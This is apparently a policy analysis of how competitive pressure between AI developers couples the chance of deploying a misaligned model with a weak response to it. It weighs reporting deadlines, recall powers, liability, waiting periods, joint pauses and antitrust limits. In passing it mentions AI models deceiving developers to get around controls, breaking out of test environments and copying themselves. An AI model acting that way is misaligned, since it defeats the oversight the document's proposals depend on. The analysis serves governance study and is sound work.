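Visible failures provoke caution, as when the Hugging Face break-in led to pauses and reviews. If race pressure causes more faults, and each visible fault makes developers more careful for a few months, some of the increase in p also lowers q.

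Suppose half of the high-pressure faults in the illustration are so obvious that the developer responds to them as well as a developer under low pressure would. The high-pressure q then falls from 0.30 to 0.175, and the multiplier from 1.48 to 1.37. The coupling would be negative only if developers under high pressure responded better on average than those under low pressure. That could happen if the faults caused by rushing were mostly crude, as in the earlier example of obvious and hidden flaws.

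The MAX is a warning against relying on this. After the first crash, which killed 189 people, the response was an advisory and a promise of new software, and regulators grounded the plane only after a second crash. If a first failure kills several million people, there may be no chance to learn from it.

Financial losses can also deter a company. In *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, Levin (2020) puts Boeing's losses in the billions of dollars, far more than the few hundred million it stood to lose on the Southwest contract. Other companies may have learned that skipping a test is most dangerous when it is most tempting. But the threat of such losses deters only companies that take the risk seriously beforehand. Boeing had every reason to avoid them, but it went ahead because it badly underestimated the chance of a crash.

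A developer that expects a weak response may also test more. In the earlier worked example, a developer with a close rival and no way to correct the model after release tests for another week if it thinks the chance of misalignment is above 47 per cent. A developer with a distant rival, and a rollback that it expects to avert four fifths of the loss, does so only if it thinks the chance is above 56 per cent. The developer under more competitive pressure is then more willing to keep testing. If this were common, the coupling would be negative.

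This compensation depends on the developer knowing how well it can respond. Boeing regarded the pilots as the backup for MCAS, and an official told the American Airlines pilots that the software and a trained pilot were meant to work together. But Boeing had kept the software out of the manual and resisted the training that would have prepared pilots for its failure. An AI developer that cut its monitoring team's budget but still relied on the team would make the same mistake, and would test too little because it expected a response the team could no longer provide.

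### What surveys have asked

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts directly about competition in a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, participants see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own; 214 of the experts completed every round. They rated the expected severity of "competitive dynamics" at 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest of 24 risks with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, they gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. If both made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the estimate fell to 7 per cent, one of the largest drops in the study.

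These numbers are high partly because the study defines catastrophe broadly enough to include a financial loss of more than $100 billion or equivalent damage to rights and institutions, as well as more than a million deaths. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. They rated only risks they knew about, and people who specialise in a risk may be unusually worried about it. Saeri and colleagues also point out that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

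The definition of competitive dynamics mainly concerns p. It describes developers or states that race to build and deploy AI and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. It does not mention withdrawing a system or disclosing a fault. Governance failure was a separate risk. Saeri and colleagues write in their discussion that developers and governments are in danger of "weakening together" instead of compensating for each other. This is close to the argument about race pressure, but it is their interpretation, not something the experts estimated.

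The study did not cover the probability that two risks would occur together or which mitigations would work, although its authors think that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. Multiplying the figures for two of the risks would not give p and q, because the categories overlap and none of the figures is the chance of a failed response given a misaligned deployment. Earlier surveys are even less useful here, because most covered the danger from AI as a whole. Forecasters in one tournament, for example, put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3 per cent, which is a figure for the end result and not for the steps that lead to it.

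A better survey would ask each expert to consider two situations, one in which a leading developer's nearest rival is a month behind and one in which it is a year behind. For each situation, the expert would estimate how likely the developer is to deploy a misaligned model, how likely a catastrophe is to follow if it does, and how common the situation is. These estimates would give a multiplier for each expert.

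Correlating the answers of different experts instead would be a mistake. Suppose half of them believe that p is 0.02 and q is 0.05, and the other half that p is 0.10 and q is 0.30, whatever the rivals are doing. The illustration's arithmetic then gives a multiplier of 1.48, although every expert believes that race pressure has no effect. Someone who is unsure which group is right should still include that correlation when estimating the total risk, but can't use it to predict what would happen if the race ended.

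### How large the multiplier could be

The evidence does not establish how strong the coupling is, so we can only calculate the multiplier under several assumptions. The first three rows use the earlier formula, with the same coefficient of variation (CV) for p and q. The last row assumes that p and q are small and lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow bell curves.

Sensitivity of the dependence multiplier (illustrative assumptions, not estimates):

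| Assumption | Correlation | Spread of p and of q | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak coupling | 0.2 | CV 0.3 | 1.02 |
| Moderate coupling | 0.5 | CV 0.6 | 1.18 |
| Strong coupling | 0.9 | CV 1.0 | 1.90 |
| Very wide spread | 0.6, between logarithms | Standard deviation of the logarithms 1.5 | About 3.9 |

The spread matters more than the correlation because the formula uses the spread twice, once for p and once for q. If the correlation in the second row were −0.5 instead of 0.5, the multiplier would be 0.82.

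In the last row, a developer one standard deviation above the typical one has about 4.5 times the typical p or q. If race pressure were the only link between p and q and affected both equally, one standard deviation of extra pressure would have to multiply each by about 3.2. That effect is large but similar to the one in the two-level illustration, where p differs fivefold and q sixfold between low and high pressure.

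The figure of 3.9 also holds only if both probabilities are small, because a lognormal variable can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. If q is kept from exceeding 1, the multiplier falls to 3.7 when q averages about 1 per cent and to 2.9 when it averages about 9 per cent.

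## Whether regulation can break the coupling

A rule can lower the risk of catastrophe without weakening the link between p and q. Suppose a law halves q for every developer, whatever its rivals are doing. In the two-level illustration, the risk also halves, but the dependence multiplier stays at 1.48 because q is still six times as high under high pressure as under low pressure. To break the coupling, a rule has to make p or q depend less on race pressure. Changing one is enough, since the two cannot rise together if one stays constant.

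| Effect of the rule | q under low and high pressure | Risk | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5% and 30% | 1.55% | 1.48 |
| Halves q everywhere | 2.5% and 15% | 0.78% | 1.48 |
| Fixes q at its average | 17.5% and 17.5% | 1.05% | 1 |
| Brings the high q down to the low one | 5% and 5% | 0.30% | 1 |
| Halves q only under low pressure | 2.5% and 30% | 1.53% | 1.56 |

Fixing q at its average breaks the coupling completely but leaves more risk than halving q everywhere, so a lower multiplier does not always mean a better rule. But nearly all the risk in the illustration comes from developers under high pressure, so a rule that stops working under pressure achieves very little. In the last row, for example, only developers with time to spare respond better, so the risk hardly falls and the multiplier rises.

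A law can reduce the effect of competitive pressure by imposing the same delay on all competitors, so that none of them falls behind by waiting. It can also take the decision away from the people who feel the pressure.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union, California and New York have the main laws on the most capable models. Their central terms are:

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
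|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation that brings a model under the strictest duties | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
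| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Under the EU Act, developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and protect the weights. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine one that refuses. These powers are only four months old, and New York's law has not yet taken effect.

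California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and critical incidents. He thinks such laws are no longer enough.

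### A minimum evaluation

None of the three laws in the table sets a minimum testing period for models. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, but a developer that expects to be rushed can write an undemanding one. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and doubts that required risk reports would be hard to game.

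A fixed minimum would weaken the coupling more. In the earlier example, a legal minimum of six weeks would cut a developer's chance of releasing a misaligned model when it has a close rival from 30 per cent to about 8 per cent, the same as with a distant rival. Then p would no longer depend on how close the rival is, so the covariance would disappear even if the response did not improve.

That result requires the hurried developer to test as well as the other developer. If it gives testers poor access, so that they have only a 5 per cent chance of finding a flaw each week instead of 20 per cent, six weeks of testing lower its chance of releasing a misaligned model only to 22 per cent. Qi's model leads to a similar warning about waiting periods in which nobody can discover anything that would block the release. A minimum therefore has to cover access, computing power and the right to retest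 a repaired model, as well as time.

Regulators would also need to know what counts as an adequate test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about an OpenAI policy framework, which it describes as presenting a sequence of steps "with unstated prerequisites" as a list of obligations. The requirements it refers to include evaluations for severe risks. A law that required these evaluations before there was an agreed standard would leave each developer to choose its own.

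### Deadlines for reporting

A 15-day limit would have moved OpenAI's report of the Medicare break-in two weeks earlier, to 27 August, a week before OpenAI released Astra. A 72-hour limit would have moved it nearly four weeks earlier.

SB 53 would probably not have covered the incident, though. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Most near misses would fall outside the definition, although other developers could learn from them before anyone is hurt.

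The fines are also small compared with what a developer might lose by disclosing. In the earlier example, a developer with a close rival discloses a fault only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 49 per cent. Adding $1 million to the penalty for concealment barely changes that threshold. A fine of 3 per cent on annual revenue of $67 billion (four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue) would be about $2 billion and lower the threshold to 46 per cent. Lowering it to 21 per cent, the threshold for a developer with a distant rival, would take a fine of about $49 billion.

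A reporting duty probably works better by making exposure more likely. Lawyers are reluctant to advise a client to break a clear deadline, and SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers. If these changes raised the chance of exposure to 60 per cent, the developer in the example would disclose both when its rival was close and when it was distant.

A reporting deadline has no effect until somebody notices the incident, which took up to 54 of the 83 days in the Medicare case. A deadline that runs from discovery may even give a company a reason not to look too hard for incidents. Reporting rules therefore need a matching duty to monitor, or race pressure will shift the delay from reporting to detection.

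### The power to block or recall

The United States has already taken a leading model off the market without a law written for that purpose. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the government ordered the company to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the country. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reports that Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

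Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger. It understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but they had given only verbal evidence of it. The Associated Press described the order as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models, in a report carried in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026).

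A government that describes itself as racing will sometimes order a popular model withdrawn on uncertain evidence. But the order against Anthropic was about misuse, and its domestic rivals kept selling. Anthropic therefore suffered the full relative loss that R measures, while the country lost little ground. A developer that expects this treatment has more reason to hide a weakness from officials. An order covering every model with the same fault would weaken that incentive, though it would set the country back further.

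A recall power lowers q if officials use it. It weakens the coupling only if they use it at least as readily when competition is intense as when it is not.

### Liability

Liability makes developers test longer and stop sooner, but in the worked example it leaves them just as sensitive to a close rival.

A penalty for each week of required testing that a developer skips would act more directly. In the example, a close rival adds $6.5 billion to the cost of each week of delay, so the weekly penalty would have to be at least that large to cancel the rival's effect. Regulators could instead make a developer that releases early withdraw the model for as long as the time it saved. The developer would then gain no lead by hurrying, unless a few weeks on the market won customers permanently.

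Most liability law is older than AI. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* argues that American common law, under which courts award damages to people harmed by others, already applies to AI systems and needs no new statute for the next few years. In Europe, a revised Product Liability Directive applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person does not have to prove negligence.

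Thezvi reports that Amodei's November essay opposes any weakening of existing liability and wants companies to remain liable even when they have complied with AI legislation. Continued liability matters if regulation also sets a minimum evaluation period. If completing a six-week minimum protected developers from lawsuits, a developer under competitive pressure would stop testing at six weeks, even if the tests had raised doubts.

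One advantage of liability over a recall power is that no official has to confront a leading company during a crisis. A court can decide years later, when the race may be over. Liability's main weaknesses are this delay and the limit on what a company can pay. Amodei and thezvi both think liability is not enough on its own.

### What Amodei proposes

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei calls for a regulator modeled on the FAA. Qualified outsiders would test every AI model above a set level of training computation. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk.

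Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* turns this into a more detailed framework, which would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if the developer also earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that developers would report serious security incidents within 15 days and publish a risk report every six months. A rating and assignment system would match evaluators to developers, to stop developers from picking the most lenient one.

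In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only when the danger was both foreseeable and imminent. The model would also have to threaten more than 50 people with death or severe injury, or threaten damage above $1 billion. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, an evaluator would report such a danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would then have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model. No other federal agency could halt a model, and the bill would override some state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports.

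Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the bill's threshold is too high. In the worked example, a government with a close foreign rival should stop a model at a 1.9 per cent chance of misalignment, but a judge would hardly call a danger imminent at those odds. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argues that the bill is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the summer, and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to change the bill.

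The essay of 30 November goes further than the draft. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a law:

- developers would assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and not only before release;
- government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release;
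- evaluators would work inside every frontier company with the same access as an employee, much as bank supervisors do;
- a significantly more capable model could not help build its successors for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days;
- an agency would set capability thresholds, and no developer could train or deploy a model beyond them without matching safeguards.

Embedded evaluators could help with both p and q. They would see how a developer prepares its tests and would be present when a warning came after release. Competitive pressure could still affect them if they depended on the company for income or access. The leaked draft would have let companies pay their auditors directly, provided the payment did not depend on the findings.

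The waiting period does best on the test for breaking the coupling. Every developer under the law would wait equally long, however close its rivals were, so no domestic company would fall behind another by waiting. The rule also covers internal deployment, which customers and journalists cannot see. Its weak point is the phrase "significantly more capable". Somebody has to decide which models qualify, and a company in a hurry would present its new model as a small improvement.

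A waiting period might not slow AI much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated the rule with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait delays it by 37. The delays are short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. This is a serious limitation if the aim is to gain years for safety research, but less serious if the aim is to test each model before it starts building others.

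OpenAI responded to the essay with its own plan, which would require companies to prove they had dealt with the risks at one level of capability before moving to the next. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out that the plan includes no role for government and no penalty for breaking the limits. Without those, a company under pressure could loosen its limits just as it can loosen a safety framework.

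### Protecting incumbents and losing to foreign rivals

Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, here meaning writing an industry's rules to keep competitors out. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, alleges that the supposedly independent evaluators have close financial and personal ties to the company. It also quotes a critic who notes that current frontier models use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times Anthropic's threshold. The threshold would cover many models no longer at the frontier, but the published framework also exempts companies below its revenue and spending limits.

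Training computation is a poor guide to which models need regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that thresholds based on it quickly go out of date and that a regulator would struggle to keep them current. They propose regulating large developers as companies, whatever models those companies build.

An exemption for small developers protects competition but preserves some of the race. A regulated company that has to wait 60 days risks its lead each day if an exempt rival is close behind. Covering every potential rival would relieve more of the pressure but make it harder for newcomers to enter. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, fewer competitors make the race safer, so entrenching incumbents might reduce the risk, though customers and anyone who distrusts the remaining companies would be worse off.

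American law also cannot impose the wait on Chinese developers. Hot Air cites an index on which Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released in November, is only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. If nothing slowed the Chinese companies, a 126-day delay would use up about a third of a 12-month lead, or more than two thirds of a six-month one. Amodei therefore wants tighter chip export controls alongside the domestic rules.

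The EU's rules reach somewhat further, because they apply to any company that sells a covered model in Europe, wherever it is based. They remove less of the competitive pressure on companies that mainly use new models internally and outside Europe.

### A regulator under the same pressure

The hardest objection is that officials may feel the same pressure as the companies they regulate. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes President Trump's answer to Amodei's September call for a slowdown: "whoever wins AI wins". A government that believes this will be most reluctant to stop a model when a foreign rival is close, which may also be when developers are rushing releases. Its recall power would then resemble the last row of the first table, lowering q only when pressure was already low.

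The FAA, which Amodei chose as a model for AI regulation, could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash but left it in service, possibly because it depended so heavily on Boeing's staff. An AI regulator could depend on developers in the same way, since few people outside the companies understand their systems. It might also have to consider foreign competition.

Giving the regulator more power doesn't solve this, and it creates a second danger, that the power could be abused for political ends. In June, Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the administration over military uses of its models, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation, warned against political favouritism. The draft bill's court order and high threshold would make such abuse harder, but they would also slow down an honest regulator facing a model that can copy itself within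 hours. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thinks the risk of abuse may be a reason to weaken the emergency shutdown power in the FRONTIER Act.

Several regulators with different interests would be less likely to fail together. A state attorney general has less reason than the president to worry about China, though California may worry about losing its AI companies. The European Commission can order a model off the European market even if Washington wants it to stay on sale. A federal law that replaced stricter state rules would remove some of this protection. Amodei now says that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as saying the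 company will make clearer that states keep a role in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

### Automatic rules and false alarms

Lawmakers can also decide on a response in advance, so that nobody has to make an unpopular choice during a crisis. The waiting period works this way, as would a rule that suspended a model for two weeks whenever a licensed evaluator confirmed that it had broken out of a test environment. Officials could still end a suspension early, but they would have to do so openly and give reasons, whereas today they can let a dangerous model stay on sale by doing nothing.

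The rule also applies when the alarm is false. In the worked example, a two-week stop costs the developer $17 billion if a close rival keeps selling, while a misaligned model that stays in use does $900 billion of harm. If the stop averts all of that harm, the rule is worthwhile as long as at least one alarm in 53 is real. Most of the $17 billion comes from the chance of losing the lead, and the rival gains what the developer loses that way. If the rival is domestic, the country loses only the $2 billion of profit, plus whatever the outage costs customers. If it costs them $10 billion, the total loss is $12 billion, and the rule is worthwhile as long as at least one alarm in 75 is real.

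By that arithmetic, a society should tolerate many false alarms, but not an unlimited number. In the earlier monitoring example, where fewer than 1 per cent of alerts were real, a rule that acted on every alert would keep the model offline permanently. The rule would need a rarer trigger that people had confirmed, but confirming it would bring back some of the discretion the rule was supposed to remove. The June order may be an example of a trigger that was too sensitive. Anthropic said that the evidence was a single narrow weakness, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases.

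A milder automatic response would make false alarms less expensive. If customers could return to an earlier model that preserved four fifths of the profit and of the developer's lead, a false alarm would cost $3.4 billion instead of $17 billion. The law could make this switch automatic and leave a full shutdown to officials. It would have to require developers to maintain a sound earlier version, which they might not do otherwise.

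Automatic rules can also be wrong from the start. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that premature regulation of poorly understood risks could be badly designed and obstruct progress. He favoured "if-then commitments", in which a company says what it will do if a model reaches a certain capability, and then keeps revising the plan. Revision is useful while people are still learning which warning signs matter, but it also lets a company under pressure remove a trigger before it is met, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

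A law is harder to change than a company's policy, but legislators can still change it. The EU says it postponed its high-risk duties for mostly practical reasons, but a government that feared losing a race could also postpone a waiting-period rule. It would have to do so in public and usually before a crisis, when opponents have time to object, whereas leaving a dangerous model on sale requires no vote.

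## Whether agreements between developers or states can break the coupling

Developers could agree among themselves, without waiting for a law, to stop whenever a certain warning appears, and governments could make the same promise to each other. In the earlier worked example, a developer with a close rival withdraws a suspect model only if it sees more than an 18.9 per cent chance of misalignment, but that threshold falls to 2.2 per cent if its rivals stop too. An agreement could therefore make developers more cautious even if they cared no more about the harm than before, because they would no longer lose the lead by stopping.

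How far the threshold falls depends on how much the developer trusts its rival to keep the agreement. If it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival will secretly continue, its threshold is 10.6 per cent. It has to be about 87 per cent sure that the rival will keep the agreement before it is as willing to stop as a developer whose only rival is distant.

The change is larger for a government. If a government values its lead at $500 billion and expects a close foreign rival to carry on, its threshold for stopping a model is 16.9 per cent. The threshold falls to 0.2 per cent if the foreign government stops its own developers as well, or to about 1 per cent if the first government is 95 per cent sure that this has happened.

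### What makes a joint stop credible

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the requirements Anthropic set. Well-resourced developers in several countries would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

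In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. According to Felstead, this was because none of them could be confident that the others would follow.

The agreement also has to include the developers close enough to take the lead. Suppose the 15 per cent weekly chance of losing the lead comes from three rivals, each contributing 5 per cent. If two of them join, the stopping threshold falls from 18.9 to 7.8 per cent. If instead there is only one close rival and it stays out, the agreement barely changes the decision.

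Members also need a reason to comply, because secretly breaking the agreement could be very profitable. In the example, a rival that keeps working while the others stop has a 15 per cent chance each week of taking a lead worth $50 billion, an expected gain of $7.5 billion a week. If the stop lasts two weeks and the others have an even chance of finding out, only a penalty above $30 billion would deter cheating. Quick detection makes the problem more manageable, because if the others noticed after one day and went back to work, the cheat would gain only about $1 billion.

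### Why an agreement on testing is not enough

If developers agreed only to test every new model for the same length of time and equally well, p under high pressure in the two-level illustration might fall from 10 to 2 per cent, its value under low pressure. The covariance would then disappear, as it would with a legal minimum, and the average risk would fall from 1.55 to 0.35 per cent.

But q would still be 30 per cent under high pressure. A developer whose model proved misaligned despite the tests would have to decide alone whether to withdraw it while its rivals kept selling, and a two-week stop would still cost it $17 billion. If the agreement also lowered q under high pressure to its value under low pressure, the risk would be 0.1 per cent.

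The nearest thing to a joint rule for the response is a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which Felstead summarises. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it. The other developers receive a warning and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes after meeting defined safety thresholds. To cover misaligned models already in use, a rule like this would need some additions:

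- a deadline for telling the other members and the authorities about a confirmed fault, even if the first warning is incomplete;
- a description of the behaviour that lets others test for it without revealing how the developer trains its models;
- a few days in which every member checks its own models for the same fault;
- rollback or shutdown of any model that has the fault, or whose developer cannot rule it out in that time;
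- a sound earlier version that each member keeps ready, with arrangements for customers who cannot safely lose the service;
- an outside body that decides when a model may return.

Incident sharing is probably the easiest part, and some evidence suggests that it works, since OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted the search in which Anthropic found its own three break-ins. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes a voluntary information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published very little about how the agreement works. Four of those members still took seven weeks between them to disclose the break-ins from Irregular's tests.

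A joint stop is harder to arrange when only one developer's model has the fault. Its rivals have no safety reason to withdraw sound products, and if they did, customers would have no alternatives. The rivals could promise not to take the developer's customers, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that American courts almost automatically condemn agreements to divide a market. A milder rule would let rivals keep selling their current models while they held back new releases and large training runs. The developer that stopped would still lose sales, but it would lose less of its lead.

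### The attempts of 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the first 1,134 signatories included Amodei and several other senior figures. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary, but did not promise to slow down themselves.

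Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories of a letter said "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. This is unusually direct evidence that people inside these companies feel race pressure, although the signatories had a reason to emphasise it because they were asking for government help. OpenAI helped shape the wording of the letter, which both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed.

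Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democratic countries then agree on common standards and limits, and that governments eventually seek a global agreement. In Holland & Knight's example of the second step, a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain rate would have to pass alignment checks before its developer could improve or deploy it further. Companies might also limit the computing power they use for training, or their use of AI to improve AI.

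Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Alberto reports that Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models because customers will not buy a dangerous product. His argument is plausible for faults that customers can see, but most of the break-ins of 2026 went unnoticed even by the organisations they affected.

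Only the first step has made much progress. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet given evaluators all the access it promised, and both have continued to release frontier models. According to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, the companies say they meant to pace this work, not stop it.

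Ten weeks after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was still asking developers to agree on a first limit. On 22 November he proposed basing it partly on perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next small piece of text. Developers would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

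The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* lists some of the figures OpenAI publishes for the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and Pachocki expects more between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. Assuming natural logarithms, GPT-4's score corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among about 2.5 equally likely continuations, and a score of 0.7 corresponds to a choice between about two.

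A limit on perplexity, unlike a limit on computing power, would also cover improvements that let a developer train a better model with the same chips. But perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all the progress between them, which may be why Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

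Pachocki's proposed limit is also hard to verify. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that OpenAI calculated its scores on a fixed sample of its own internal code. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the test, and other developers use different data. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. Altman backed the proposal, but a day later Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) found no signed agreement and no public reply from other developers.

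Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord of 29 September. Forbes and the Associated Press reported that it provides for a board committee, besides the internal controls and outside auditor mentioned earlier. The Accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". In his reply to Pachocki, Altman wrote that the signatories had also agreed to establish safety standards, and that perplexity could help with these. Gizmodo reported that Trump chose Jay Clayton on 4 October to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". An auditor might find out whether a company follows its own controls, but none of the reported terms commits one company to stop when another does, so the Accord leaves most of the race pressure in place.

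Four days before the Accord, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. The channel could help one government learn sooner about a dangerous model in the other country, but it doesn't oblige either government to stop anything.

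| Attempt | Binding? | What outsiders can verify | Models already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | No | Who signed | Not covered |
| Amodei's September call | No, though two companies made promises | Whether evaluators get the promised access | Covered if evaluators can examine them |
| Pachocki's limits | No, only a proposal | Very little until developers share a test | Not covered |
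| White House Accord | No | Internal controls, through an auditor | Possibly covered by those controls |
| US–China dialogue | No duty to stop | Whether the two governments meet | Incident reports only |

None of the five contains a joint rule for withdrawing a model. If they worked as written, they would improve p more than q.

### What antitrust law may forbid

Companies that want to pause together also have a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat some agreements, including those between competitors to limit output, as illegal per se, without considering any justification. A joint pause could look like an agreement to limit output, since the companies would be agreeing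 not to develop or sell new products.

Felstead concludes that the risk depends on the form of the pause:

| Arrangement | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses | Easier to defend, although one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
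| The developers sign a pausing agreement with each other | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| A statute makes them all stop at a set threshold | Largely gone, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The private arrangement with the least legal risk also does the least to reduce race pressure, because a credible agreement needs commitments, notification, verification and penalties, and a plaintiff could use each of these to prove that the agreement exists.

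Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about AI, because the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy.

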